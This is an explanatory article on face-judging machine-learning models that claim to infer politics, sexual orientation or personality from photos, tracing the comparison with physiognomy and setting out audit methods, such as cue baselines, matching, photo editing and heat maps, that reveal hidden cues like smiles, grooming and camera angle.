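# Which cues face-judging AI models rely on, and what the history of physiognomy means for governing them

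## What are face-judging models, and why are they compared with physiognomy?

A face-judging model is a machine-learning system that takes an image of a face and outputs a claim about the person, such as how they vote, what their personality is like, whether they are gay, or whether they are likely to commit a crime. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) describes one such model, built from the photos of 1,085,795 people on Facebook and a dating website. It takes an ordinary profile photo and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the person is a conservative rather than a liberal.

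Critics call such work physiognomy, the practice of inferring character, ability or moral worth from a person's face or body. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces the practice to ancient Mesopotamia and reports that it largely fell out of favour with the end of the Third Reich. The University of Aberdeen's exhibition *Reading the Face* classes it as a pseudoscience. The word has since come back into use, and *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) applies it to chatbots that edit portraits on request.

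Judging a face differs from identifying one. Face recognition answers whether two photos show the same person, and anyone who knows the person's name can check the answer. Judging a face also differs from reading an expression, which concerns how someone feels at the moment. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an early critic of physiognomy, made this second distinction in 1778. In the definition that Andrews and colleagues quote, physiognomy finds the constitution of mind and heart in the form of the body, "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions". Psychologists still make the distinction. *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions* (Over and Cook, 2026) reserves the term "first impressions" for judgements of traits and excludes judgements of emotion, age and attractiveness. The distinction is harder to maintain in a photograph, because people read trustworthiness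 into a smile even though it is a passing expression.

### From photograph to score

Many other systems follow the same plan as Kosinski's. He used commercial software to find the face in each photo, cropped the image tightly around it, which removed most of the background, and resized the crop to 224 by 224 pixels.

A face-recognition network called VGGFace2 then turned each crop into a face descriptor, a list of 2,048 numbers. The network had been trained on more than three million other images, without political labels, to produce similar lists for two photos of the same person.

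The next step fits a classifier to the descriptors. Kosinski used logistic regression, which gives each number x in the descriptor a weight w, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈x₂₀₄₈))

Fitting means choosing the weights and the constant b so that p is high for people who call themselves conservative and low for those who call themselves liberal. He also tried deep neural networks at this step, but they did not do substantially better.

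The last step is to test the classifier on new people. With 2,048 weights to adjust, a classifier could look accurate just by fitting quirks of the people in its training data. Kosinski therefore split his sample into thirty parts, fitted the weights on twenty-nine, and scored the people in the remaining part. He repeated this until everyone had a score from a classifier fitted without their photo.

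Nobody specifies what the 2,048 numbers in the descriptor represent. Even a tightly cropped photo includes the smile, glasses, beard and angle of the head, and any of these can affect the numbers. Newer systems work differently. Some train one large network to go directly from pixels to a judgment, and a chatbot that accepts photos needs only a question in plain words, but these systems also receive everything in the picture.

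### Reading the score

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a model as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen conservative a higher conservatism score than a randomly chosen liberal. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. Kosinski's model reached 72% on American dating-site users, so it put 28 of every 100 conservative-liberal pairs in the wrong order.

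Kosinski's AUC of 72% measures how often the model correctly orders two faces when one is known to be conservative and the other liberal. That is easier than labelling a single face, although news reports often treat an AUC as the share of people labelled correctly. An AUC of 72% corresponds to a gap of 0.83 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the groups are equally large, the best cut-off labels about 66% of individuals correctly. On the same assumptions, a model with an AUC of 60% labels about 57% correctly.

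### What the model learned to reproduce

A model learns to reproduce a label, and a high score shows only that it does so. How meaningful the score is depends on where the label came from.

Kosinski's labels came from dating-site users, who chose their own politics from a menu. He kept those who picked "conservative", "very conservative", "liberal" or "very liberal", and excluded centrists, libertarians, greens and people who did not know, who made up about half of the total. The 72% result is therefore evidence that photos of self-declared conservatives differ from photos of self-declared liberals, but it is little evidence of how well the model would work on the excluded half. People's descriptions of their own politics also depend on who is around them. Kosinski notes that a "liberal" in Mississippi might have answered "conservative" in Massachusetts.

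Other models learn from official records. Andrews and colleagues discuss one by Wu and Zhang, which learned to pick out Chinese men with a criminal record from their identity photos. A high score here means that the photos of men with and without a record differ. Whether a man has a record depends on police and courts as well as on what he did, and Andrews and colleagues point out that poorer people are more likely to be arrested and convicted.

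A label can also be other people's impression of a person. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, built a model that assigns a face to one of the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types, a popular scheme of four either-or choices such as introvert or extravert. The labels came from votes on a website, the Personality Database, and none of the people pictured took a test. Training gave more weight to faces with many votes and to choices on which the voters agreed, and it ignored a face's label for any choice where the leading answer had 75% of the votes or less. On 216 new people, the model reached an average AUC of 74% across the four choices.

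Even with 100% accuracy, the model would only predict what voters on a website believe about a person, and all of those voters could be wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their output "apparent personality". The problem arises when a customer ignores the word "apparent" and treats the output as the person's actual personality.

This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the thing it is named after. Accuracy can't show this because it only measures agreement with the label. Andrews and colleagues found that none of the face-judging studies they examined in detail had established construct validity.

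### Cues and confounds

A cue is any feature of an image that changes the model's output. If the score for "trustworthy" rises when the same woman smiles, her smile is a cue. A cue is hidden if it is not what the model is said to measure, like a shirt collar at the bottom of the picture in a classifier that supposedly works from faces.

Facial morphology is the stable shape of the face, such as the distance between the eyes. Self-presentation is how people choose to appear. For example, a man can change how he looks in his dating profile photo by taking off his glasses and holding the camera high, without changing the shape of his face. Kosinski accepts that profile photos contain both kinds of information. He later said, in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, that much of the signal in them likely comes from self-presentation, expression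 and head orientation, though he believes that stable features also play a part.

A confound is something that differs between the groups compared and could produce the result without the claimed cause. For example, American conservatives are older on average than American liberals, so a model that detected only wrinkles would do better than chance at guessing politics. Kosinski checked for this by comparing only pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity, and the AUC among American dating-site users fell from 72% to 68%. A confound in the data becomes a hidden cue only if the model's output depends on it. Finding that out takes separate tests, such as heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output.

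Cropping a photo to the face does not solve the problem. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* explains that camera distance and a slight head tilt both alter the proportions a program measures from a flat picture. Differences in how people hold their phones can therefore look like differences in bone structure.

### How well people judge faces

People make the same judgements all the time, and psychologists have studied them for about a century. *Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which people formed an impression after seeing a face for 34 milliseconds, and looking for longer than 200 milliseconds did not change it. People also agree about who looks competent or threatening, and children of three and four already share much of the adult consensus. But Over and Cook cite growing evidence that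 impressions vary more between observers than researchers had thought, partly because people tend to trust faces that resemble their own.

Even when people agree on which faces look trustworthy, their judgments are a poor guide to who is trustworthy. In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of .14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are, which means that looks account for about 2% of the variation in trustworthiness. The correlation is statistically significant, but Foo and colleagues judged it unlikely to be of practical use. Some individual studies had more favourable results. In one that Over and Cook describe, men with wider faces exploited their partners more often in a money game, and strangers who saw only their photos trusted them less. But Over and Cook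 also list several studies that found no link between looking trustworthy and being so.

Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, report that impressions can differ as much between photos of one person as between different people. If so, an experiment that shows judges one self-chosen photo per person partly measures how people choose their photos.

The clearest illustration comes from guessing wealth. For *The Visibility of Social Class from Facial Cues*, Bjornsdottir and Rule collected 160 dating-profile photos of Americans, half with incomes above $150,000 and half below $35,000. They removed the backgrounds, turned the photos grey and excluded anyone with glasses or a beard. Students, and then a second group of online workers, sorted the faces into rich and poor. Their accuracy was .61 and .64 on a scale called A′, where .50 is guessing. When the researchers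 repeated the task with 160 standardised laboratory photos of neutral expressions, accuracy dropped to .52. Scientific American reports these results as about 57% correct with the dating photos and 51.5% with the standardised ones.

The cues the judges used also changed. In the dating photos, faces that other people rated as attractive, healthy and intelligent tended to belong to rich people. In the laboratory photos, that link disappeared, and the remaining cue was a slightly more cheerful resting expression among students from richer families. When the same students smiled for the camera, accuracy fell to .50.

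The drop from 57% to 51.5% may partly reflect differences between the people photographed, as well as the photography. The people in the laboratory photos were Canadian undergraduates, half of them East Asian, whom Bjornsdottir and Rule sorted by family income, with cut-offs at $60,000 and $100,000. The income gap was narrower than the one between the dating-site groups, and the money was mostly their parents'. The result with smiles avoids this problem because it involves the same faces. In *Consistent Facial Cues to Social Class Across Two Different Western Contexts*, Bjornsdottir, Morgan and colleagues (2025) later compared Canadian and Icelandic photographs and found that judges were accurate only for the Canadians.

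According to Scientific American, the accuracy of guesses about men's sexual orientation similarly fell from 58% with photos the men had posted of themselves on dating sites to 52% with photos friends had posted of them.

Kosinski argues that human accuracy doesn't limit what a machine can do. People correctly tell conservatives from liberals in about 55% of pairs, while his model did so in 72%. Humans may miss or misread cues that software learns from a million examples. That is a fair point about ability, but the photos are still a problem. The model learned from the same kind of self-chosen pictures that help human judges, and a program that is better at finding small differences will also be better at finding differences in lighting and pose.

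### The dispute over the word

Andrews and colleagues use the word "physiognomy" because, in their view, these models infer inner character from outward appearance as Lavater did in the eighteenth century and Lombroso in the nineteenth, with no sounder basis and the same potential for harm. Kosinski replies, in The Debrief's *Disturbing Study Says Facial Recognition Can Determine Political Affiliation*, that the old physiognomy rested on superstition and racist theory, but that the lack of support for its claims "does not automatically mean that they are all wrong". The word also fits some models better than others. By Lichtenberg's definition, a model that relies on smiles and camera angles would not count as physiognomy, even if its makers sell it as a way to read character.

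## How can an audit find out which cues a model uses?

An auditor can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it relies on bone structure or on smiles, because either can raise accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) lists what the auditor of an image model often wants to know: which hidden cues the model uses, which images they affect, where in the picture they appear, and how they relate to the evidence that matters for the task. Several tests can find these cues, which computer scientists call shortcuts, but each provides only some of this information.

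### Cue-only baselines

The easiest test uses only the photos and their labels, not the model. The auditor records a few cues in every photo, such as smiling, glasses and head angle, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from those cues alone. The classifier's AUC shows how well the cues predict the label.

Suppose 70% of the conservatives in a set of photos smile and 50% of the liberals do. A smile-only classifier gives smiling people a score of 1 and everyone else 0. In a random conservative-liberal pair, the classifier is right if only the conservative smiles, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and wrong if only the liberal smiles, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The other half of the pairs are ties, which count as half right. The AUC is therefore 0.35 + 0.50/2 = 0.60, or 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.5)/2.

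A smile alone does nearly as well as a face-judging model that scores 0.65 on these photos. The 0.60 is also a lower bound on what hidden cues can achieve, because any list of cues leaves something out and a longer list could only add information. Few auditors would have listed shirt collars before *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen, 2023) found them with a heat map. Listed cues are also crude, since recording a smile as yes or no ignores how broad it is.

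The bound applies to what hidden cues could predict, which may differ from what the model uses. The model could get its whole 0.65 from jaw shape, even on photos where smiling would have given 0.60. An auditor can learn more about which cues the model uses by fitting the baseline to the model's scores instead of the labels, although this shows only that smiling faces tend to get higher scores.

The list must also exclude face shape. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) used 39 listed attributes to predict which faces are labelled "Attractive" in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photos, and reached an AUC of 0.880. The attributes include lipstick and eyeglasses, but also "Oval Face" and "Big Nose", so grooming cues alone could score lower than 0.880. In the same analysis, smiling and lipstick generally raised the predicted attractiveness of faces labelled female and lowered it for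 faces labelled male. These opposite effects would partly cancel in a baseline that gives each cue the same weight for all faces, making the cues look weaker than they are.

### Matching pairs on a cue

In a matched test, the auditor recomputes the AUC using only pairs of people who are alike on the cue, as Kosinski did for age, gender and ethnicity. In the invented example, both people smile in 35% of pairs and neither does in 15%, so half of all pairs match. The smile-only classifier can't tell the two people in a matched pair apart, so its AUC drops to 0.50.

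If the model that scored 0.65 stays at 0.65 on the matched pairs, its accuracy doesn't come from smiling. If it drops to 0.62, it must be scoring 0.68 on the unmatched half, so part of its accuracy comes from smiling and the rest from other cues.

A drop to 0.50 would be suspicious, because if a yes-or-no smile were the only thing that separated the two groups' scores, the model could not have scored above 0.60 before the drop. Either the auditor matched on something finer, such as the breadth of the smile, or the matched sample is too small or otherwise unusual.

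Subtracting AUCs can't replace matching, because AUCs aren't additive. The smile-only classifier is 0.10 above chance and the model is 0.15 above chance, which would suggest that smiling explains two thirds of the model's success. But if the model scores 0.62 on matched pairs, it keeps 0.12 of its 0.15 when smiling can't help it.

Matching photos on a cue is only as accurate as the measurement of that cue, and auditors often use software to measure it. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked faces that two emotion-recognition models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Among faces that annotators saw as White, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of those seen as Black and 37.7% of those seen as Southeast Asian. An auditor who used such a model to match photos by expression would often pair a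 smiling face with an unsmiling one, and more often for some groups than for others.

### Masking, blurring and cropping

An auditor can also remove part of the picture and check whether the model stays accurate. Masking covers a region, cropping cuts away the surroundings, and blurring removes detail but leaves colour and brightness. Researchers have tested sexual-orientation classifiers on blurred images. If a model stays accurate when the face is hidden, the cues that remain in the picture are enough to produce its result.

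A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan noted in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that a score may drop simply because the network never saw such an unnatural image in training. Even a change of crop can lower accuracy. *Faces or Models?* (2026), an audit of expression-recognition software, used very tight crops throughout because some of the models quickly lost accuracy with looser ones.

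Retraining the model on the altered photos solves this problem but produces a different model. Testing the new model shows how much information the altered photos still contain, but the original model may have used different information.

### Standardised photographs

Standardised photographs control many cues at once. *Faces or Models?* used the FACES database, which contains 2,052 photos of 171 adults. Each person posed six expressions twice, with the same lighting, head position and background. If a model does well on dating photos but no better than chance on photos like these, it probably relied on a cue that the standard conditions removed.

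The conditions remove only the cues that the photographer controls. Beards and tanned skin may remain, and a person who tries to look neutral may still look cheerful, as the richer students in Bjornsdottir and Rule's study did. Auditors can check expression in FACES, because 154 raters recorded which of the six expressions they saw in the photos.

The two sets of photos may also show different people, as Bjornsdottir and Rule's dating and laboratory photos did, so the cleanest design uses photos of the same people taken under both conditions.

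Auditors also need to look at the photos themselves, because a collection's description can be wrong. Khan and Stinson sampled two emotion datasets that supposedly contained natural, "in-the-wild" expressions. They judged 46.5% of the sampled images in one and 35.3% in the other to be posed.

### Editing one feature

Of the audit methods, editing photos is the closest to an experiment. The auditor changes one feature of a photo, leaves everything else alone, and compares the model's scores for the two versions. Both versions show the same person, so differences between people can't explain any difference between the scores.

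*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested this method where the right answer was known. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the view of the X-ray was linked to the diagnosis. They varied the strength of this link in ten steps, from 0.50 to 0.95, and used an image generator to change only the view. As the link grew stronger, the AUC on the edited images fell toward chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more gradually, so an auditor who tested only the originals would have missed much of the problem.

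Similar edits work on faces. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, found that changing a single grooming cue shifted the age estimates of most of the seven models they tested. Sano, Shi and Kawabata (2024), in *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, warped 80 portraits in five steps along the shape differences that go with looking attractive, dominant, or masculine or feminine, and their 35 participants' ratings changed with the shape.

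An auditor can also use software to search for a small, meaningful edit that changes the model's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies this method to a classifier that detects smiling. If the answer flips when an edit changes something irrelevant and leaves the mouth the same, the classifier may have learned a shortcut.

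The main danger is that the editing software can follow correlations in its own training data and change more than the intended feature. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editing method that was meant to make young faces look old but also put dark patches on some women's chins, because older men in the data more often had beards. If the audited model's score changed after such an edit, the cause could be the wrinkles or the patches.

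Generating new faces from a text prompt gives even less control. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) tested gender classifiers on generated faces. One classifier correctly identified the gender of 98.6% of the women generated as happy and 92.2% of those generated as unhappy. But changing a word in the prompt can change the hair, make-up and apparent age as well as the mouth. The generator also affects the results. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared two versions of one image generator and found that, with the newer version's images, accuracy rose for some combinations of classifier and attribute and fell for others.

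### Training on one source and testing on another

A shortcut often works only in the collection where the model learned it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photos of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other photos from the same search, but its accuracy on a separate test set was only 82%. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had learned to use faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training photos, accuracy rose to 90%.

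Testing a model on photos from a second source gives only limited evidence about which cues it uses. People choose their own photos on both Facebook and dating sites, so a model that relies on camera angle could do well on both. If the model does poorly on the second source, the reason may be different raters, a different definition of the label or poorer images.

Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, combined this test with editing. They began with 183 studio portraits of white adults, for which volunteers had rated qualities such as trustworthiness and dominance. They turned each portrait into numbers in three ways:

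- a face-recognition network produced 128 numbers
- an object-recognition network produced 100,352, which they condensed to 26
- software took 30 measurements, such as the width of the nose

Simple linear models then learned to predict the ratings from each set of numbers. On four other collections, with new raters and mostly new faces, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.55 with the face-recognition numbers and 0.43 with the object-recognition numbers. It was 0.38 with the measurements, which the software could produce for only three of the collections.

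For the editing test, Keles and colleagues made versions of one collection of studio portraits in grey, without hair, or with equalised brightness. The face-recognition and object-recognition models had explained almost the same amount of variation in the ratings of the original portraits. After the edits, the correlation fell by an average of 0.28 for the object-recognition models and by only 0.05 for the face-recognition models. The two kinds of model therefore relied on very different cues, despite their similar results on the original portraits.

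These networks are old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The result slightly supports Kosinski's method, which also starts from a face-recognition network. But the edited portraits were all of neutral faces seen from the front, so the test can't show whether such a network ignores smiles or head angle.

Keles and colleagues also checked whether each model predicted the quality it was trained on. The trustworthiness model was better at predicting how feminine or criminal a face looked to people than how trustworthy it looked. So even a model that uses only the face can predict other qualities better than the one it is named for.

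### How heat maps work

Grad-CAM, the heat-map method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works on networks that scan an image with many small pattern detectors. In the last scanning layer, detector k produces a grid of numbers, Aᵏ. The entry Aᵏᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the strength of the detector's response at that place. If y is the model's score for an answer such as "conservative", the method first gives each detector a weight:

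αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The derivative ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score changes when the detector's response at that place increases slightly. Z is the number of cells in the grid, so αₖ is the average of these derivatives. The heat map L is the weighted sum of all the grids:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only the places that count in favour of the answer. The map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photo 224 pixels wide.

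Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, gives every pixel its own value. It compares the photo x with a baseline image x′, usually a black one. If F is the model's score, the value for pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from black to the full photo. The derivative measures the score's sensitivity to pixel i at each stage, and the integral averages that sensitivity over the stages. The method multiplies this average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the total change in the pixel. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing 20 to 300 steps.

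The averaging matters because a score can level off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as the pixel rises to 2. At 2 the derivative is zero, which would suggest that the pixel had no effect. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative over the whole path, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. It then multiplies that average, 0.5, by the pixel's total change of 2, and correctly gives the pixel a value of 1.

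The pixels' values add up to F(x) − F(x′), the photo's score minus the black image's score. If the photo scores 0.9 and the black image 0.1, the values add up to 0.8.

The choice of baseline can distort the map. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so black hair or black glasses frames get a value of zero even if the model depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that theirs was the only method that met a set of reasonable conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved that it is the only method that meets each of four revised sets of conditions. But these conditions only cover how to divide a score among pixels, so meeting them doesn't show what the pixels depict.

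### What a heat map leaves out

If a heat map highlights the jaw, the model may be responding to the jaw's shape, a beard, a shadow, or a tilt of the head that makes the jaw look longer, since all of these change the same pixels.

Grad-CAM loses information about which cue the model used because it adds the detectors' weighted values at each location into a single number. If one detector responds to stubble, with a value of 3 at the jaw and a weight of 0.5, and another responds to sharp edges, with a value of 4 and a weight of −0.2, the map shows 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 at the jaw. A different pair of detectors could produce the same 0.7, so the auditor has to use the other tests to find the cause, for example by removing the beard in an edited copy or matching photos on head angle.

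Rasmussen and colleagues ran into this problem with their politics classifier. The maps for women highlighted the eyes and mouth, which suggested that the model was using facial expression. But happiness correlated with the model's predictions about equally for men and women, so it didn't explain why these regions mattered more for women. The researchers left the question open.

A heat map also doesn't show which cues people use when they judge a face. In an eye-tracking study by Sano and colleagues, participants looked mainly at the eyes, nose and mouth of each portrait. Grad-CAM heat maps of a network trained on the same participants' ratings highlighted broader areas, including the eyebrows and brow ridges.

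Heat maps can also miss a shortcut completely. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut in X-rays and dog photos. They confirmed that the models depended on these signals, then tested four heat-map methods, including Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM. The maps could reveal a tag or stripes to someone who already knew what to look for. They were less effective for blur, and they sometimes highlighted a planted signal in a model that did not use it.

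Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 users. Those who were not warned about the shortcut failed to detect it with any of the tools, and heat maps did not reliably help even those who were warned. This is a serious weakness for audits of face-judging models, because background blur and image quality are plausible hidden cues in portraits.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results. A second classifier, trained on heat maps, could identify which models had a shortcut even when a person could see nothing unusual. But training this classifier requires example maps from models with and without the shortcut, which the auditor of a finished commercial product will rarely have.

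### When a prediction survives the controls

If a model still scores 0.60 after an auditor has removed the background and matched the photos on smiling, glasses and head angle, cues the auditor did not control for may explain that score. Even if the model does use face shape, the differences it detects may not be inborn, because weight, dental care and ageing all change a face, and they vary with income and way of life. A biological explanation needs separate evidence, such as a measured difference in bone structure and a known process that would produce it.

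An experiment by Datta and colleagues shows that a signal can remain after controls even when biology plays no part. They had image-editing models produce gay and straight versions of portraits, and found that the two sets differed in how open and how wide the mouths were. They then kept only the middle 60% of images by mouth opening, to roughly select neutral expressions. The two sets remained separable at 0.72, well above chance. Part of this may come from expression, since the selection did not control for mouth width. But none of it can come from a biological difference between gay and straight people, because the editing models created the differences.

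## What did the sexual-orientation classifiers pick up?

Wang and Kosinski described the most disputed face-judging model, which predicts sexual orientation, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans* (2018). They collected profile photos of white Americans aged 18 to 40 from a dating website and labelled each person gay or straight by the sex of the partner they were looking for. The final set had 35,326 photos, about half of which showed gay people.

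Wang and Kosinski used the method that Kosinski later used to predict political orientation. VGG-Face, a face-recognition network trained to tell 2,622 celebrities apart, turned each cropped face into a descriptor of 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these to 500 and fitted separate logistic regressions for men and women. With one photo per person, the model reached an AUC of 81% for men and 71% for women. With five photos, it reached 91% and 83%. People who judged the same photos reached 61% for men and 54% for women.

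Combining five photos of a man removes one-off features, such as an odd shadow, and keeps those that recur. The recurring features include the shape of his face, but also his glasses, his beard and his habit of holding the phone low. The rise from 81% to 91% is therefore not evidence that the classifier relied on face shape in particular.

Wang and Kosinski tried to isolate facial shape with a second model. Face++, a commercial program, marked points along the outline of the face, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and the model received only the distances between those points. With five photos per person, it reached 85% for men and 70% for women. The outline alone gave 75% and 63%. They argued that grooming could hardly explain this, because people can't easily change the outline of their faces.

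### The appeal to prenatal hormones

Wang and Kosinski also averaged the faces that the model rated most and least likely to be gay. The average gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the average straight man. The average lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average straight woman.

Wang and Kosinski linked this pattern to prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, androgens (male sex hormones) in the womb produce sex differences in both the face and the brain, so male fetuses that receive too little androgen and female fetuses that receive too much are more likely to become gay and to have faces less typical of their sex. They also suggested hormonal reasons for the average gay man's fainter beard and lighter skin.

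The study measured no hormones, so the argument depends on the differences being in the faces themselves.

### Make-up, glasses and beards

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell noticed other differences in the same averaged faces. The straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the lesbian didn't, and the gay man and the lesbian both had traces of glasses. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions to find out whether habits like wearing makeup or glasses differ between gay and straight people.

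Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Straight women under 40 wore contact lenses more often than women attracted to women. Both groups reported poor eyesight at roughly the same rate, which suggests the difference in contact lens use was a matter of taste.

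Two of the answers count against the hormonal explanations. Men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as straight men, which fits a change of fashion between generations better than a lack of androgens before birth. Straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which is a simpler explanation than hormones for their darker skin.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then built a baseline for women that used only simple cues. For each pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither wore it. This was right 63% of the time, which implies that the share of eyeshadow wearers differed by about 26 percentage points between the groups. Adding six questions, on make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%. The network had reached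 71% from one photo. Height, a physical trait that differs between the groups, gave only 51%.

This result is strong for women but provides little evidence about men. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published no figure comparable to the network's 81% on men, or to its results with five photos. Their survey respondents were also not the people in the photos. The survey therefore shows that self-presentation carries enough information to reach 70%, but the network could have reached 71% some other way.

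### Camera height

Eyeshadow barely moves the points that Face++ marks, so it can't explain the results of the model that received only the distances between those points. Camera height might explain them, because a phone held below the face is closer to the chin than to the forehead, which makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead shorter. A phone held above the face has the opposite effect.

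Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, straight women from above, and gay men and lesbians from directly in front. These angles would make gay men seem to have smaller jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians seem to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. Wang and Kosinski attributed these same differences to hormones. Nostrils show more from below, and in the averaged faces they are darker on the straight man and the lesbian, which offers some support for the proposal.

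The explanation also requires VGG-Face to respond to pose, and it does. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on VGG-Face's output, and it identified every right-facing head among 576 test images. Another of his classifiers distinguished happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time.

Later measurements gave the camera-height idea only modest support. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis, used Face++ to estimate head angles in a new set of dating photos. The up-down angle correlated with sexual orientation at 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men, which correspond to AUCs of about 56% and 52% if the angles follow bell curves. The strongest correlation was with sideways tilt among men, at 0.16, or an AUC of about 59%. Leuner concluded that head pose was not correlated with orientation, which is too strong, because an AUC of 59% from tilt alone is substantial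 when the network itself reached 68% for those men. But camera height, the cue that was supposed to mimic a hormonal effect, was barely related to orientation in men. Leuner had discarded photos with a steep angle, as Wang and Kosinski had, so the result applies to the kind of photo they used.

### Does the prediction replicate?

Leuner's dataset had 20,910 photos of 10,372 people aged 18 to 35. They came from many countries, and most were white or Asian. The other replication, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), used 31,762 photos of 15,464 white Americans from one dating site, and matched gay and straight users on age and number of photos. It is also a chapter of the dissertation *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). Both replications used VGG-Face and logistic regression, as the original study had.

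| Study | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, several photos | Women, several photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 81% | 71% | 91% (five) | 83% (five) |
| Leuner | 68% | 77% | 78% (three) | 88% (three) |
| Dawei Wang | 64% | 69% | 80% (five) | 73% (five) |

Both replications support the basic finding, since every figure is well above 50%, but they don't support its original size. For men, the one-photo AUC fell from 81% to 68% and 64%, and in both replications women became the easier group to classify from one photo. The samples differed in age, ethnicity and website, any of which could have contributed to these changes. Leuner suggested that the presence of some straight transgender women in the new data might have made the women easier to classify.

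Leuner's replication also has a serious confound. The straight people's photos all came from a general dating site, but about 90% of the gay men's photos that Leuner downloaded, and 93% of the lesbians', came from sites only for gay users. Leuner pointed out that a classifier could do well by recognising which site a photo came from, for example by how the site compresses images. Dawei Wang's replication is better because all its photos came from one site.

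A complaint about the original data remains unresolved. The statistician Andrew Gelman published it on his blog, in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, on behalf of an anonymous psychologist. A collaborator of the psychologist had reshuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski shared, repeated their selection of photos, and obtained AUCs below 57%. Gelman has not checked the analysis. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the shared files to protect people's identities, but they said this should change the results only minimally. A mistake in the reshuffling, such as separating faces from their labels, would also push the AUC towards chance. Until this is resolved, the replications are a safer guide to accuracy than the original's 81% and 91%.

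### Predictions without a visible face

Leuner shrank each cropped photo to a grid of five by five pixels, which leaves 25 patches of colour and no recognisable eyes, nose or jaw. A new classifier trained on these patches reached 63% for men and 72% for women, and Leuner's version of the distances-only model reached 62% and 72%. The colour patches therefore predicted sexual orientation about as well as facial shape did. The differences between websites could account for part of the colour result, since the effects of lighting and compression remain after the blurring.

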